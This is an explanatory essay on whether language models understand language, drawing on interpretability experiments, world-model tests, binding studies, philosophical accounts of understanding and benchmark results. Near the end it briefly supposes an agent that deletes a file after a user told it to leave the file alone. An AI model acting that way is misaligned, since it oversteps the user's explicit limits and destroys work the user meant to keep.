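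In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) repeated the work with seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Mistral. They report that the models learned very similar features of the board, and that matching these to the real board without labelled examples was up to 99% accurate.

Othello very closely fits the idea that a sentence's meaning is the change it makes. The move "D3" changes the board instead of describing it as an English sentence might, and a player who knows how each move changes the board knows everything about what the moves mean. But the board is never in doubt, so the network's information state always contains a single possibility. These experiments therefore can't show whether a model handles sentences that leave several possibilities open, as most sentences do.

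### Two ways to the same corner

A network might predict legal moves well without a fully accurate model of the board. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, use a variant of Connect 4 to show how easily this can happen. Players drop discs into seven columns until all of them are full, so a move is illegal only if its column is already full. If the columns are 1,000 discs high, a program that picks columns at random, without tracking the board, will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

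Vafa and colleagues therefore look further ahead than the next move. Let $L(s)$ be the set of all continuations that a model treats as possible after the sequence $s$. If the model has the right states, then for any two sequences

$$L(s_1) = L(s_2) \quad \text{exactly when } s_1 \text{ and } s_2 \text{ lead to the same state}$$

This gives two tests. Two taxi routes that end at the same corner should allow the same onward journeys. Routes that end at different corners should differ in at least one onward journey, though the difference may appear only several turns later.

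The researchers converted taxi rides in Manhattan into directions such as "east" and "north", and trained networks to predict the next one. The networks did very well by the usual standards. Nearly 100% of their turns were possible, they usually found the shortest route, and their activity seemed to encode where the taxi was. But they did badly on the new tests. When the researchers reconstructed the street map implied by a network's directions, it contained streets with impossible orientations and flyovers above other streets. The networks also handled detours badly, as a driver might who had learned many routes but not the city. Tests on Othello and logic puzzles gave similar results.

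These results are compatible with the success of the Othello probes because the methods measure different things. A probe tests whether the network's activity contains the state, an intervention tests whether the state affects the output, and Vafa and colleagues test whether *only* the state affects it. A network's activity could contain an almost perfect record of the board, and its output could still depend on the order in which the discs were played.

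Their test would be too strict for ordinary language. Partee's two openings about the marbles describe the same state of the world but allow different continuations, so a competent speaker would fail the test. To work for conversation, the test would need a state that includes what the speakers have mentioned as well as what is true, as Heim's card file does.

### Three boxes

Consider a short text:

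> The key is in the red box, the coin is in the blue box and the ring is in the green box. Ann swaps the contents of the red and blue boxes. Then she swaps the contents of the blue and green boxes.

The contents of the boxes, listed in the order red, blue, green, change as follows:

$$(\text{key}, \text{coin}, \text{ring}) \longrightarrow (\text{coin}, \text{key}, \text{ring}) \longrightarrow (\text{coin}, \text{ring}, \text{key})$$

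The key ends up in the green box, though this isn't stated in any sentence. A model that relied on which words occur together would probably choose the red box. If Ann made the same swaps in the opposite order, the key would end up in the blue box.

To answer, a model must first keep track of which thing goes with which box. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, studied this with short texts that place each person in the capital of a different country, for example Alice in that of France and Bob in that of Thailand. They found that the model gives the members of each pair matching tags, which it adds to their vectors. For the $k$-th pair, with the person $e$ and the country $a$, the activity is roughly

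$$z_e = f_E(e) + b_E(k) \qquad\qquad z_a = f_A(a) + b_A(k)$$

The first term in each sum represents the person or country, and the second is the tag. When someone asks about Bob, the model looks for the country whose tag matches his.

The researchers swapped the tags of the two countries in a LLaMA model with about 30 billion weights and changed nothing else. The model's accuracy fell from 99% to 0% for the first person and from 100% to 3% for the second, because it now put Alice in Bangkok and Bob in Paris. When they swapped the people's tags as well, the pairs matched again and accuracy returned to 97% and 99%. Similar changes using random vectors had almost no effect. The text was identical throughout, so a direct route from the earlier words to the later ones can't explain the changed answers. Feng and Steinhardt found such tags in every sufficiently large model they examined from two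 families, although one question-answering task used a different mechanism.

The tags resemble the numbers on Heim's cards. *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024), which used texts about the contents of boxes, reports that part of the model's internal activity encodes the order in which the text mentions things, and that changing this activity affects which contents the model assigns to which box. So in the example, the model may associate the key with the red box because both belong to the first pair. The model uses order of mention, a fact about the text, to keep track of the boxes.

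Nobody moves in the story about Alice and Bob, but Li, Guo and Andreas studied sequences of changes in 2025. They trained language models to work out the result of many rearrangements in a row. The models learned to combine neighbouring steps with each other first, rather than update the arrangement after each step. In the example, Ann's two swaps together move the contents of the red box to the green box, those of the green box to the blue and those of the blue box to the red, whatever the boxes contain. Eight swaps combine into four such steps, then two, then one, which suits a network with a limited number of layers. Some models first ruled out half of the six possible arrangements by checking whether the number of swaps was odd or even, since an even number can produce only three of them and an odd number only the other three.

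This fits the dynamic view well. A combined step is a change that could apply to any arrangement of the boxes, rather than a description of them, and Veltman takes the meaning of a sentence to be this kind of change. However, rearrangements are unusually regular, and a model could handle them this way without treating ordinary sentences the same way.

Now suppose that Bob left the room after the first sentence. He still thinks that the key is in the red box, so a reader has to track his belief separately from where the key is. In 2025, Prakash and colleagues studied stories in which two characters change things and may not see what the other does. They found that a large Llama model tags each combination of character, object and state by order of mention, and looks back for the matching tag when someone asks what a character believes. If the story says that one character can see the other,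 the model uses a further tag to add the second character's actions to what the first believes. A model's record of a story can therefore include states that it doesn't treat as true, which a simple list of facts could not.

### Giving a word a new meaning

In all of these experiments, "key" and "box" kept their usual meanings. But a user can tell a chatbot, "From now on, I'll call the green box the bank." To follow her, the model has to link "bank" to that box for the rest of the conversation, even though the word's standing vector still reflects money and rivers.

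Models have been able to do something like this for years. GPT-3 quickly began using "north" for a different direction when Patel and Pavlick rotated the directions on a grid, and GPT-4 chose the name "Marion Starlight" itself.

People also change how they use words without announcing it. In a 1986 experiment, Herbert Clark and Deanna Wilkes-Gibbs had pairs of people arrange cards showing abstract figures. One person could see the right order and had to describe the figures to the other. At first, a speaker might say that a figure looked like someone ice skating with both arms stretched out in front. After a few rounds, the two had settled on "the ice skater", a name that a newcomer might not have understood.

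In 2024, Hua and Artzi reported on a similar game with models that accept images. Some models could follow a partner whose descriptions grew shorter, but they did not shorten their own without being told to. Some, such as GPT-4, did so only when given heavy-handed instructions.

Despite this difference between following and producing, the models may still have been able to revise what words stood for, since a model that understands "the ice skater" has already linked the phrase to a particular figure. People shorten their descriptions partly to save effort, but a chatbot has no comparable reason to be brief, and its training may even have rewarded long and careful answers. The models did lack the habit of proposing a new convention and relying on the partner to accept it. This matters if, as Lewis thought, a language depends on people's expectations of each other.

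Even when a model follows a definition it has read, a static theorist can say that the definition is part of the context and that the general rule from expressions and contexts to contents has not changed. The weights are the closest thing a model has to that rule, and the conversation does not change them. By this standard, only training changes the rule.

### What remains after the conversation

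The link between "bank" and the green box ends when the conversation with the user ends. In a new conversation, the model starts from the same weights and has no record of her boxes. By contrast, a person who has played the card game can remember the ice skater the next day.

Many chatbots now have a memory that carries information from one conversation to another. In the simplest design, the system saves notes such as "The user calls the green box the bank" and adds them to the text the model reads next time. The expression lasts between conversations, and the model has to reconstruct the state by reading it. By contrast, the people in the memory experiment by Bransford and colleagues forgot the exact words but remembered the scene.

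Even within one conversation, a model's activity depends only on its weights and the text so far, so if the system deleted the activity and ran the model over the same text, it would arrive at the same state again. The experiments with beakers, discs and tags show that the model does have a state, since changing the activity changes what comes next even when the text stays the same. But that state depends more on the words than a person's does, and if a note leaves something out, the model can't fill the gap from a memory of the scene.

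Training does make lasting changes. The models that learned to call Paris "City 50337" kept the name without reading any distances again, and false claims from training held up better in an argument than false claims from a prompt. But models can use what they read in a conversation more flexibly than what they learned in training, because the reversal curse affects only the latter.

In people, the first kind of change often leads to the second without anyone arranging it. A conversation with an ordinary chatbot affects the weights only if developers later train a model on the conversation or on something derived from it. Without such training, a user who corrects a model's use of a word changes what it writes for the moment, but not what the word means to it in later conversations.

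The evidence on the four conditions is uneven.

| Condition | Evidence that models can meet it | Limits and gaps |
|---|---|---|
| A state distinct from the sentence | Li, Hopkins and colleagues changed an Othello board inside a network, and Feng and Steinhardt changed who lived where, without changing the text. | The text and the weights determine the state, and probes on Li, Nye and Andreas's models often got whole situations wrong. |
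| The sentence changes the state as its meaning requires | In Yamakoshi and colleagues' experiment, exchanging the vectors of near-synonyms had no significant effect, but exchanging those of words that pointed to different people did. | In Vafa and colleagues' tests, routes to the same place could allow different continuations. None of these experiments tested "might". |
| Later expressions depend on the changed state | Changing beakers, discs or tags changed the next instruction, move or answer in the expected way. | The taxi networks coped badly with detours. |
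| The pairing of words with contents can change | GPT-3 picked up rotated directions from examples, and further training gave GPT-3.5 a lasting new name for Paris. | Changes made in conversation don't reach the weights, and the models in Hua and Artzi's game rarely introduced shorter names themselves. |

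## What would count as understanding

Suppose a model reads the story about Ann's boxes, keeps track of every swap and answers every question correctly. Whether it has understood the story depends on what happens inside the model and on what we mean by "understand". People who agree about everything the model does can still disagree about whether to call it understanding.

### What a listener might need

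A neighbour tells a woman, "The ice on the pond is thin." For Bender and Koller, she understands him if she works out what he wants to get across, probably that she should stay off the ice. We could test a listener for this by making remarks without stating their point. A philosopher who follows Brandom would look instead at which conclusions she draws, such as that the ice might break, and which she rejects.

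Her words may also have to stand for the right things. If Harnad is right, she must be able to recognise some things directly, such as ice or water. If a word gets its reference from a community and its history, testing her alone can't show what she is talking about, because someone from another community could pass the same tests and mean something else by the word.

Many philosophers who write about understanding in general would require the woman to grasp why something is so. *Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026) describes James Woodward's proposal that grasping why means being able to answer questions about what would happen if things were different. For example, she might know that the ice would be safe after another week of frost, or that it would hold a dog but not a horse.

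Wittgenstein's example of the builder and his assistant suggests judging whether someone understands by what she does, such as walking round the pond. Some people think she must also know what certain experiences are like. Chen and colleagues quote the philosopher Stephen Turner, who imagines a mother telling her 13-year-old daughter that she doesn't know what love is. The mother means that the girl hasn't felt it, so a better definition wouldn't help. There is no widely accepted way to measure experience, so there is no agreed test for this requirement.

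### One kind of understanding or several?

In *The Singleton Fallacy*, Sahlgren and Carlsson (2021) argue that it is a mistake to look for a single requirement for understanding. They imagine someone carrying a heavy load towards a door and calling out "Door!" One person points at the door and answers "Yes, it is." He knows what the word refers to but has missed the request. Another takes the load and leaves the door shut. He has misread the request but understood that the speaker needed help.

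They distinguish four kinds of understanding. Structural understanding is being able to use a word coherently with other words, and referential understanding is being able to identify what it stands for. Social understanding is working out what a speaker wants, and performative understanding is being able to do, or at least attempt, what the words describe. A person can have some of these abilities without others. Someone can write well about gymnastics without being able to do a backflip, and the patient S.A. could match most spoken words to pictures but could hardly match sentences to drawings.

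Sahlgren and Carlsson criticise Bender and Koller's definition of understanding as recovering intents. A scripted program that books restaurant tables can sort replies into a few intents, such as accepting or refusing a time. They argue that, under this definition, the program would understand language more fully than a model that reads almost as well as people do. Bender and Koller could reply that the program understands very little because it pairs only a handful of expressions with intents.

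Sahlgren and Carlsson also claim that once a system's behaviour is complex enough, it makes no practical difference whether it "really" understands. Their example is a robot doorman that sees the boxes in someone's arms, hears "Door!" and opens the door. But if there are several kinds of understanding, we still need to find out which ones a system has. The doorman can see and act, so it has kinds of understanding that a text-only model lacks, and its success is weak evidence about whether such a model understands.

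### Having the answer and knowing why

Chen and colleagues compare two imaginary programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP has a table of real measurements, and gets 83% of a test right. EQUATION calculates the distance from the formula

$$d = \tfrac{1}{2} g t^2$$

where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity and $t$ the time. It ignores air resistance, so it gets only 76% right. On an account that equates understanding with the test score, LOOK-UP understands falling objects better. On a *model-based* account, which looks at a system's internal structure, EQUATION does, because it represents how distance depends on time.

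An *ability-based* account can also favour EQUATION if the ability has to extend to new cases. If the table has entries for 2 and 3 seconds but not for 2.5, LOOK-UP has no answer for 2.5 seconds, while EQUATION gives 30.6 metres. If we replace $g$ with its value on the Moon, EQUATION gives 5.1 metres, which answers one of Woodward's questions about how things might have been different. The two accounts then agree about which program understands more, but they still disagree about whether the formula is the understanding or only explains it.

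*Machine understanding* treats history and experience as requirements that one can add to either account. Suppose that an AI therapist has learned about a patient called Alex, and that talking to a very similar woman, Alex B., would have left it in exactly the same state. Intuitively, it understands Alex but not Alex B., whom it has never met. If that is right, understanding depends partly on history, and we could not detect the difference by testing the system or examining its internals.

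*An Essay concerning machine understanding* holds that language gets its meaning from its relation to concepts that work like small theories, a view close to the model-based one. For example, a child who gets cotton candy on her first trip to the zoo will expect it on every later trip. She may be wrong, but she has generalized beyond the case she knows, which LOOK-UP can't do. The essay warns against treating its criteria as tests to pass, since a system might meet them without understanding.

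### Sharing a concept without the experience

A patient tells a medical chatbot "I have a headache", though the chatbot has never had one. Patrick Butlin asked in 2021 whether such a system could share our concept of a headache. He distinguished three ways in which two thinkers' concepts can match:

1. They can have the same *content*, which for Butlin means that they refer to the same thing.
2. They can have the same *cognitive significance*, which concerns how a thinker is aware of the thing. In an example from Brian Loar, two people are watching a man on television and don't realise that they also see him on the train every morning. One says "He is a stockbroker", meaning the man on television, and the other thinks he means the man on the train. They have the same man in mind, but they have misunderstood each other.
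3. They can have the same *conception*, which is the body of information that goes with the concept.

Butlin argues that understanding requires the first kind of match and perhaps the second, but that conceptions can differ a great deal. In an example from Tyler Burge, a patient thinks he has arthritis in his thigh, although arthritis affects only joints. He still has the concept of arthritis, which is why a doctor can correct him. A chatbot's conception of headaches would be incomplete in the opposite way, with excellent textbook knowledge but no experience.

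Butlin doesn't think this rules out understanding. Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind from infancy, understood English, and someone born without legs can understand a sentence about a player kicking a penalty. A critic could reply that Keller had other sensations, while a chatbot may have none. But even if a few concepts, such as pain, require experience, others, such as arthritis, may not.

Having a concept also requires being able to recombine it. Under this condition, which Butlin takes from Gareth Evans, anyone who can think that her skin is red and that a plant is green must also be able to think that her skin is green. Butlin thought that a chatbot designed to diagnose patients could have concepts of skin and rashes, because its job would depend on getting facts about them right. He denied that GPT-3 could, because its only function was to continue text. The difference between the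 two is smaller if, as Mollo and Millière argue, training on human preferences can give a language model's states the function of tracking things other than words.

### Concepts, facts and principles inside a model

Beckmann and Queloz start from the idea that understanding means seeing connections. They distinguish three levels of understanding in language models and look for an internal mechanism for each.

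*Conceptual understanding* connects different descriptions of the same thing through a feature that stands for the thing however someone describes it. The main example is a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge that Templeton and colleagues found in Claude 3 Sonnet. It responded to descriptions of the bridge in several languages and to pictures of it, and reached its highest activity only for that bridge. When the researchers fixed the feature at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. This shows that the feature affects what the model writes, though at a strength that never occurs in normal use.

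*State-of-the-world understanding* connects concepts to form facts. For example, weights in the feed-forward layers can link the feature for the bridge to one for San Francisco. This level also includes tracking changes, as the network trained on Othello did, though it seemed to rely less on its board representation in the last few moves of a game. Researchers suspect that simpler rules of thumb work well enough once few squares are left.

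*Principled understanding* connects many facts through one rule. Its mechanism is a *circuit*, a part of the network that carries out a general procedure. Nanda and colleagues trained a small network on addition modulo 113, in which numbers wrap round like the hours on a clock. For example, 55 + 71 is 126, which is 13 more than 113, so the answer is 13. The network saw only examples, and it soon got all of these right but did badly on new sums, so it had apparently memorised the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the examples, its accuracy on new sums rose to nearly 100%.

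The researchers found that it was now turning each number into an angle and adding the angles. It scored each possible answer $c$ to the sum $a + b$ roughly as follows, using five different values of $k$:

$$\text{score}(c) = \sum_{k} \cos\left(\frac{2\pi k\,(a + b - c)}{113}\right)$$

A cosine is highest after a whole number of turns, so the right answer, 13, gets the maximum score for every $k$. With $k = 1$ alone, 12 and 14 would score 0.998, almost as much as 13, but with $k = 40$ they would score −0.61. Adding the scores for several values of $k$ therefore gives 13 a clearly higher total than the other answers. The change happened only when training penalised large weights, which favoured a compact procedure over a long list of memorised sums.

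This is much more like EQUATION than LOOK-UP, but the network only partly passes Woodward's test. It can work out the answer if 55 is changed to 56, but not if the clock has 100 hours, because 113 is built into the procedure. Beckmann and Queloz call such understanding *crystallized*, because training fixes it, and contrast it with *fluid* understanding, the ability to find a new principle while working on a problem.

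### Good mechanisms among shortcuts

Large models keep their shortcuts rather than replacing them with circuits like this one. Beckmann and Queloz describe these models as a "motley mix" of mechanisms that work in parallel. A version of Claude 3.5 added 36 and 59 to get 95 by combining one mechanism that put the total at about 92 with others that worked out how the total ended, including one for the last digit.

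Sometimes a worse mechanism outweighs a good one. Researchers found a circuit that checks whether an argument is logically valid, but mechanisms that respond to the argument's subject matter can outweigh it. Models were less likely to accept "All apples are vegetations. All vegetations are institutions. Some apples are institutions" than an argument about apples being fruit, though Beckmann and Queloz count both as valid.

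Researchers can partly separate the two kinds of mechanism. Merullo and colleagues measured how much small changes to different parts of a model increased its average error across many inputs. Removing the parts where changes had little effect on average made the model worse at reciting text word for word and at answering questions from memory, but largely preserved its logical reasoning and its ability to answer questions about a text it was given.

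Beckmann and Queloz acknowledge that people also use shortcuts. They think the difference is that people can override a shortcut and look for a simpler principle that covers more cases, which makes human understanding trustworthy. But many people never do this for addition, and we still say they understand it. The comparison with people seems less important than the practical problem that a correct answer doesn't show which mechanism produced it, so it is weak evidence that the model will get the next case right.

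Ray Choudhury, Rogers and Augenstein (2022), in *Machine Reading, Fast and Slow*, proposed a standard that takes this into account. A system must give the right answer, rely mainly on information that a competent reader would also find relevant, and keep doing both in new cases that such a reader could handle. Suppose a model reads that one film came out in 1932 and another in 2003, and correctly says which came out earlier. If the researchers change "earlier" to "later", its answer should change too. They tested small models that are now obsolete. On comparison questions like this one, the larger of these models tended to use the right information but still had trouble with new cases.

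### Defining a haiku and writing one

Exams work for people because people tend to misunderstand things in predictable ways. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* gives the example of someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables, instead of five, seven and five. She will make the same mistake when she defines a haiku and whenever she writes one, so one question about the definition is enough to catch it.

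The paper treats an interpretation of a concept as a function $f$ that labels each possible example or definition as right or wrong. Let $f^*$ be the correct interpretation and $F_h$ the set of all interpretations that people might have. A set of questions $S$ is a *keystone* if it contains just enough questions to guarantee that, for every $f$ in $F_h$,

$$f(x) = f^*(x) \text{ for all } x \in S \quad \Rightarrow \quad f = f^*$$

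Answering the keystone questions correctly then guarantees understanding of the concept only if the interpretation is in $F_h$. A model that can misunderstand haikus in ways no person would may answer the same questions correctly and still have the concept wrong. The paper calls such cases *potemkins*, after the fake villages supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great.

To look for them, the researchers asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. When a definition was correct, they asked the model to recognise examples of the concept, produce one and edit one. GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, filled a gap in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then acknowledged that it didn't.

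The models' definitions were nearly always correct, but after giving a correct definition they got 40% of the production tasks and 40% of the editing tasks wrong. They were wrong about 27% of the time when recognising examples, which the paper reports as an error rate of 0.55 on a scale where guessing scores 1.

The argument works only if people can use any concept they can define. Ryle's chess player, who could recite everything an expert told him and still played stupidly, suggests that this isn't always true. The researchers answer the worry that their tasks were too hard with examples of mistakes that people who understood the concept wouldn't make. Giving people the same tasks would be a better answer.

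They also tried a stricter keystone, in which a model had to give the definition and correctly recognise several examples. This only modestly improved its chances of getting ten further questions right. But ten correct answers is a demanding standard, since a system that is right 90% of the time would get all ten right only about 35% of the time.

In two further tests, models judged their own answers. In the first, a model produced an example or a non-example of a concept and later had to say which it was. In the second, it wrote and answered questions related to an exam question it had got right, then marked its answers. o3-mini was the best model on the first test, while Claude 3.5 was among the worst on that test but the best on the second. If both tests measured how coherent a model's concepts are, we would expect the rankings to agree more. The tests may partly measure how readily a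 model calls an answer correct.

All these models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the rates are poor evidence about current systems, but the warning about exams doesn't depend on the rates. However, a person or model can fail in ways that healthy people don't and still understand. S.A.'s trouble with sentences, for example, doesn't show that he failed to understand the drawings.

### New rules, new proofs and finished tasks

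The ARC tests were designed to measure fluid understanding. In the original version, a system sees a few pairs of coloured grids, must work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Beckmann and Queloz report that models usually do worse than people on these tests, but scores have risen sharply. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, scored about 5%. That December, ARC Prize, which runs the tests, reported that OpenAI's o3 had scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with far more computing power.

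OpenAI had trained o3 on the public practice puzzles, but the test used different ones. The result makes it hard to argue that such systems can apply only principles fixed in training, but it doesn't show what kind of mechanism found the rules.

A correct proof of a theorem that nobody had proved before would be similar evidence. A model can't have copied such a proof, and a program can check each step, so the proof would show that the model can reach correct conclusions well beyond its training text. If a person wrote the proof, it would also be good evidence that she could do the easier exercises in the same field. The argument about keystones is a reason to check this for a model rather than assume it.

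Agents that carry out long tasks provide evidence about action. If a user asks an agent to fix a fault in a program and the program then works, the instruction has guided what the agent did, and the result doesn't depend on how a reader interprets the agent's words. This is evidence about the whole agent, though, and Chen and colleagues recommend specifying whether a claim is about a trained model alone or a model with tools and other resources. Failures are harder to interpret. An agent that deletes a file after a user tells it to leave the file alone may have misunderstood the instruction, or understood it but not followed it.

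These results are little help in deciding whether a model's words refer to things or whether it has experiences. Someone who thinks "ice" refers to ice only because of the word's history will look at where the model's words came from, however well it reasons. Someone who thinks understanding requires feeling something will want evidence that the model feels.

The table lists the six requirements, the evidence on whether current systems meet them, and the kind of dispute that remains. A dispute is empirical if further tests could settle it. It is about the word "understanding" if people could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether the word applies.

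| Requirement | Evidence for current systems | Kind of dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Pairing expressions with the right content | Chatbots usually respond sensibly to what a user wants, including when the user doesn't spell it out. | Empirical about how reliable this is; about the word if a system must also have intentions of its own |
| Drawing the right inferences | Models can solve new problems, but subject matter can distort their judgement of logic. | Mostly empirical |
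| Referring to the right things | Models learn their words from people who used them to refer, and many models now also process images. | Mostly about the word, since it depends on which theory of reference is right |
| Grasping why something is so | Researchers have found general procedures inside networks, and ARC scores have risen sharply. Shortcuts exist alongside the procedures. | Empirical about which mechanism produces an answer; about the word if a mixture has to count as understanding or not |
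| Using what is said in action | Agents can carry out instructions with tools. Models from 2024 and early 2025 often failed to use concepts they had defined. | Mostly empirical; about the word if only a system with a body can act |
| Conscious experience of meaning | No accepted test exists. | Whether models have experiences is a question of fact that nobody yet knows how to test; whether understanding requires them is about the word |
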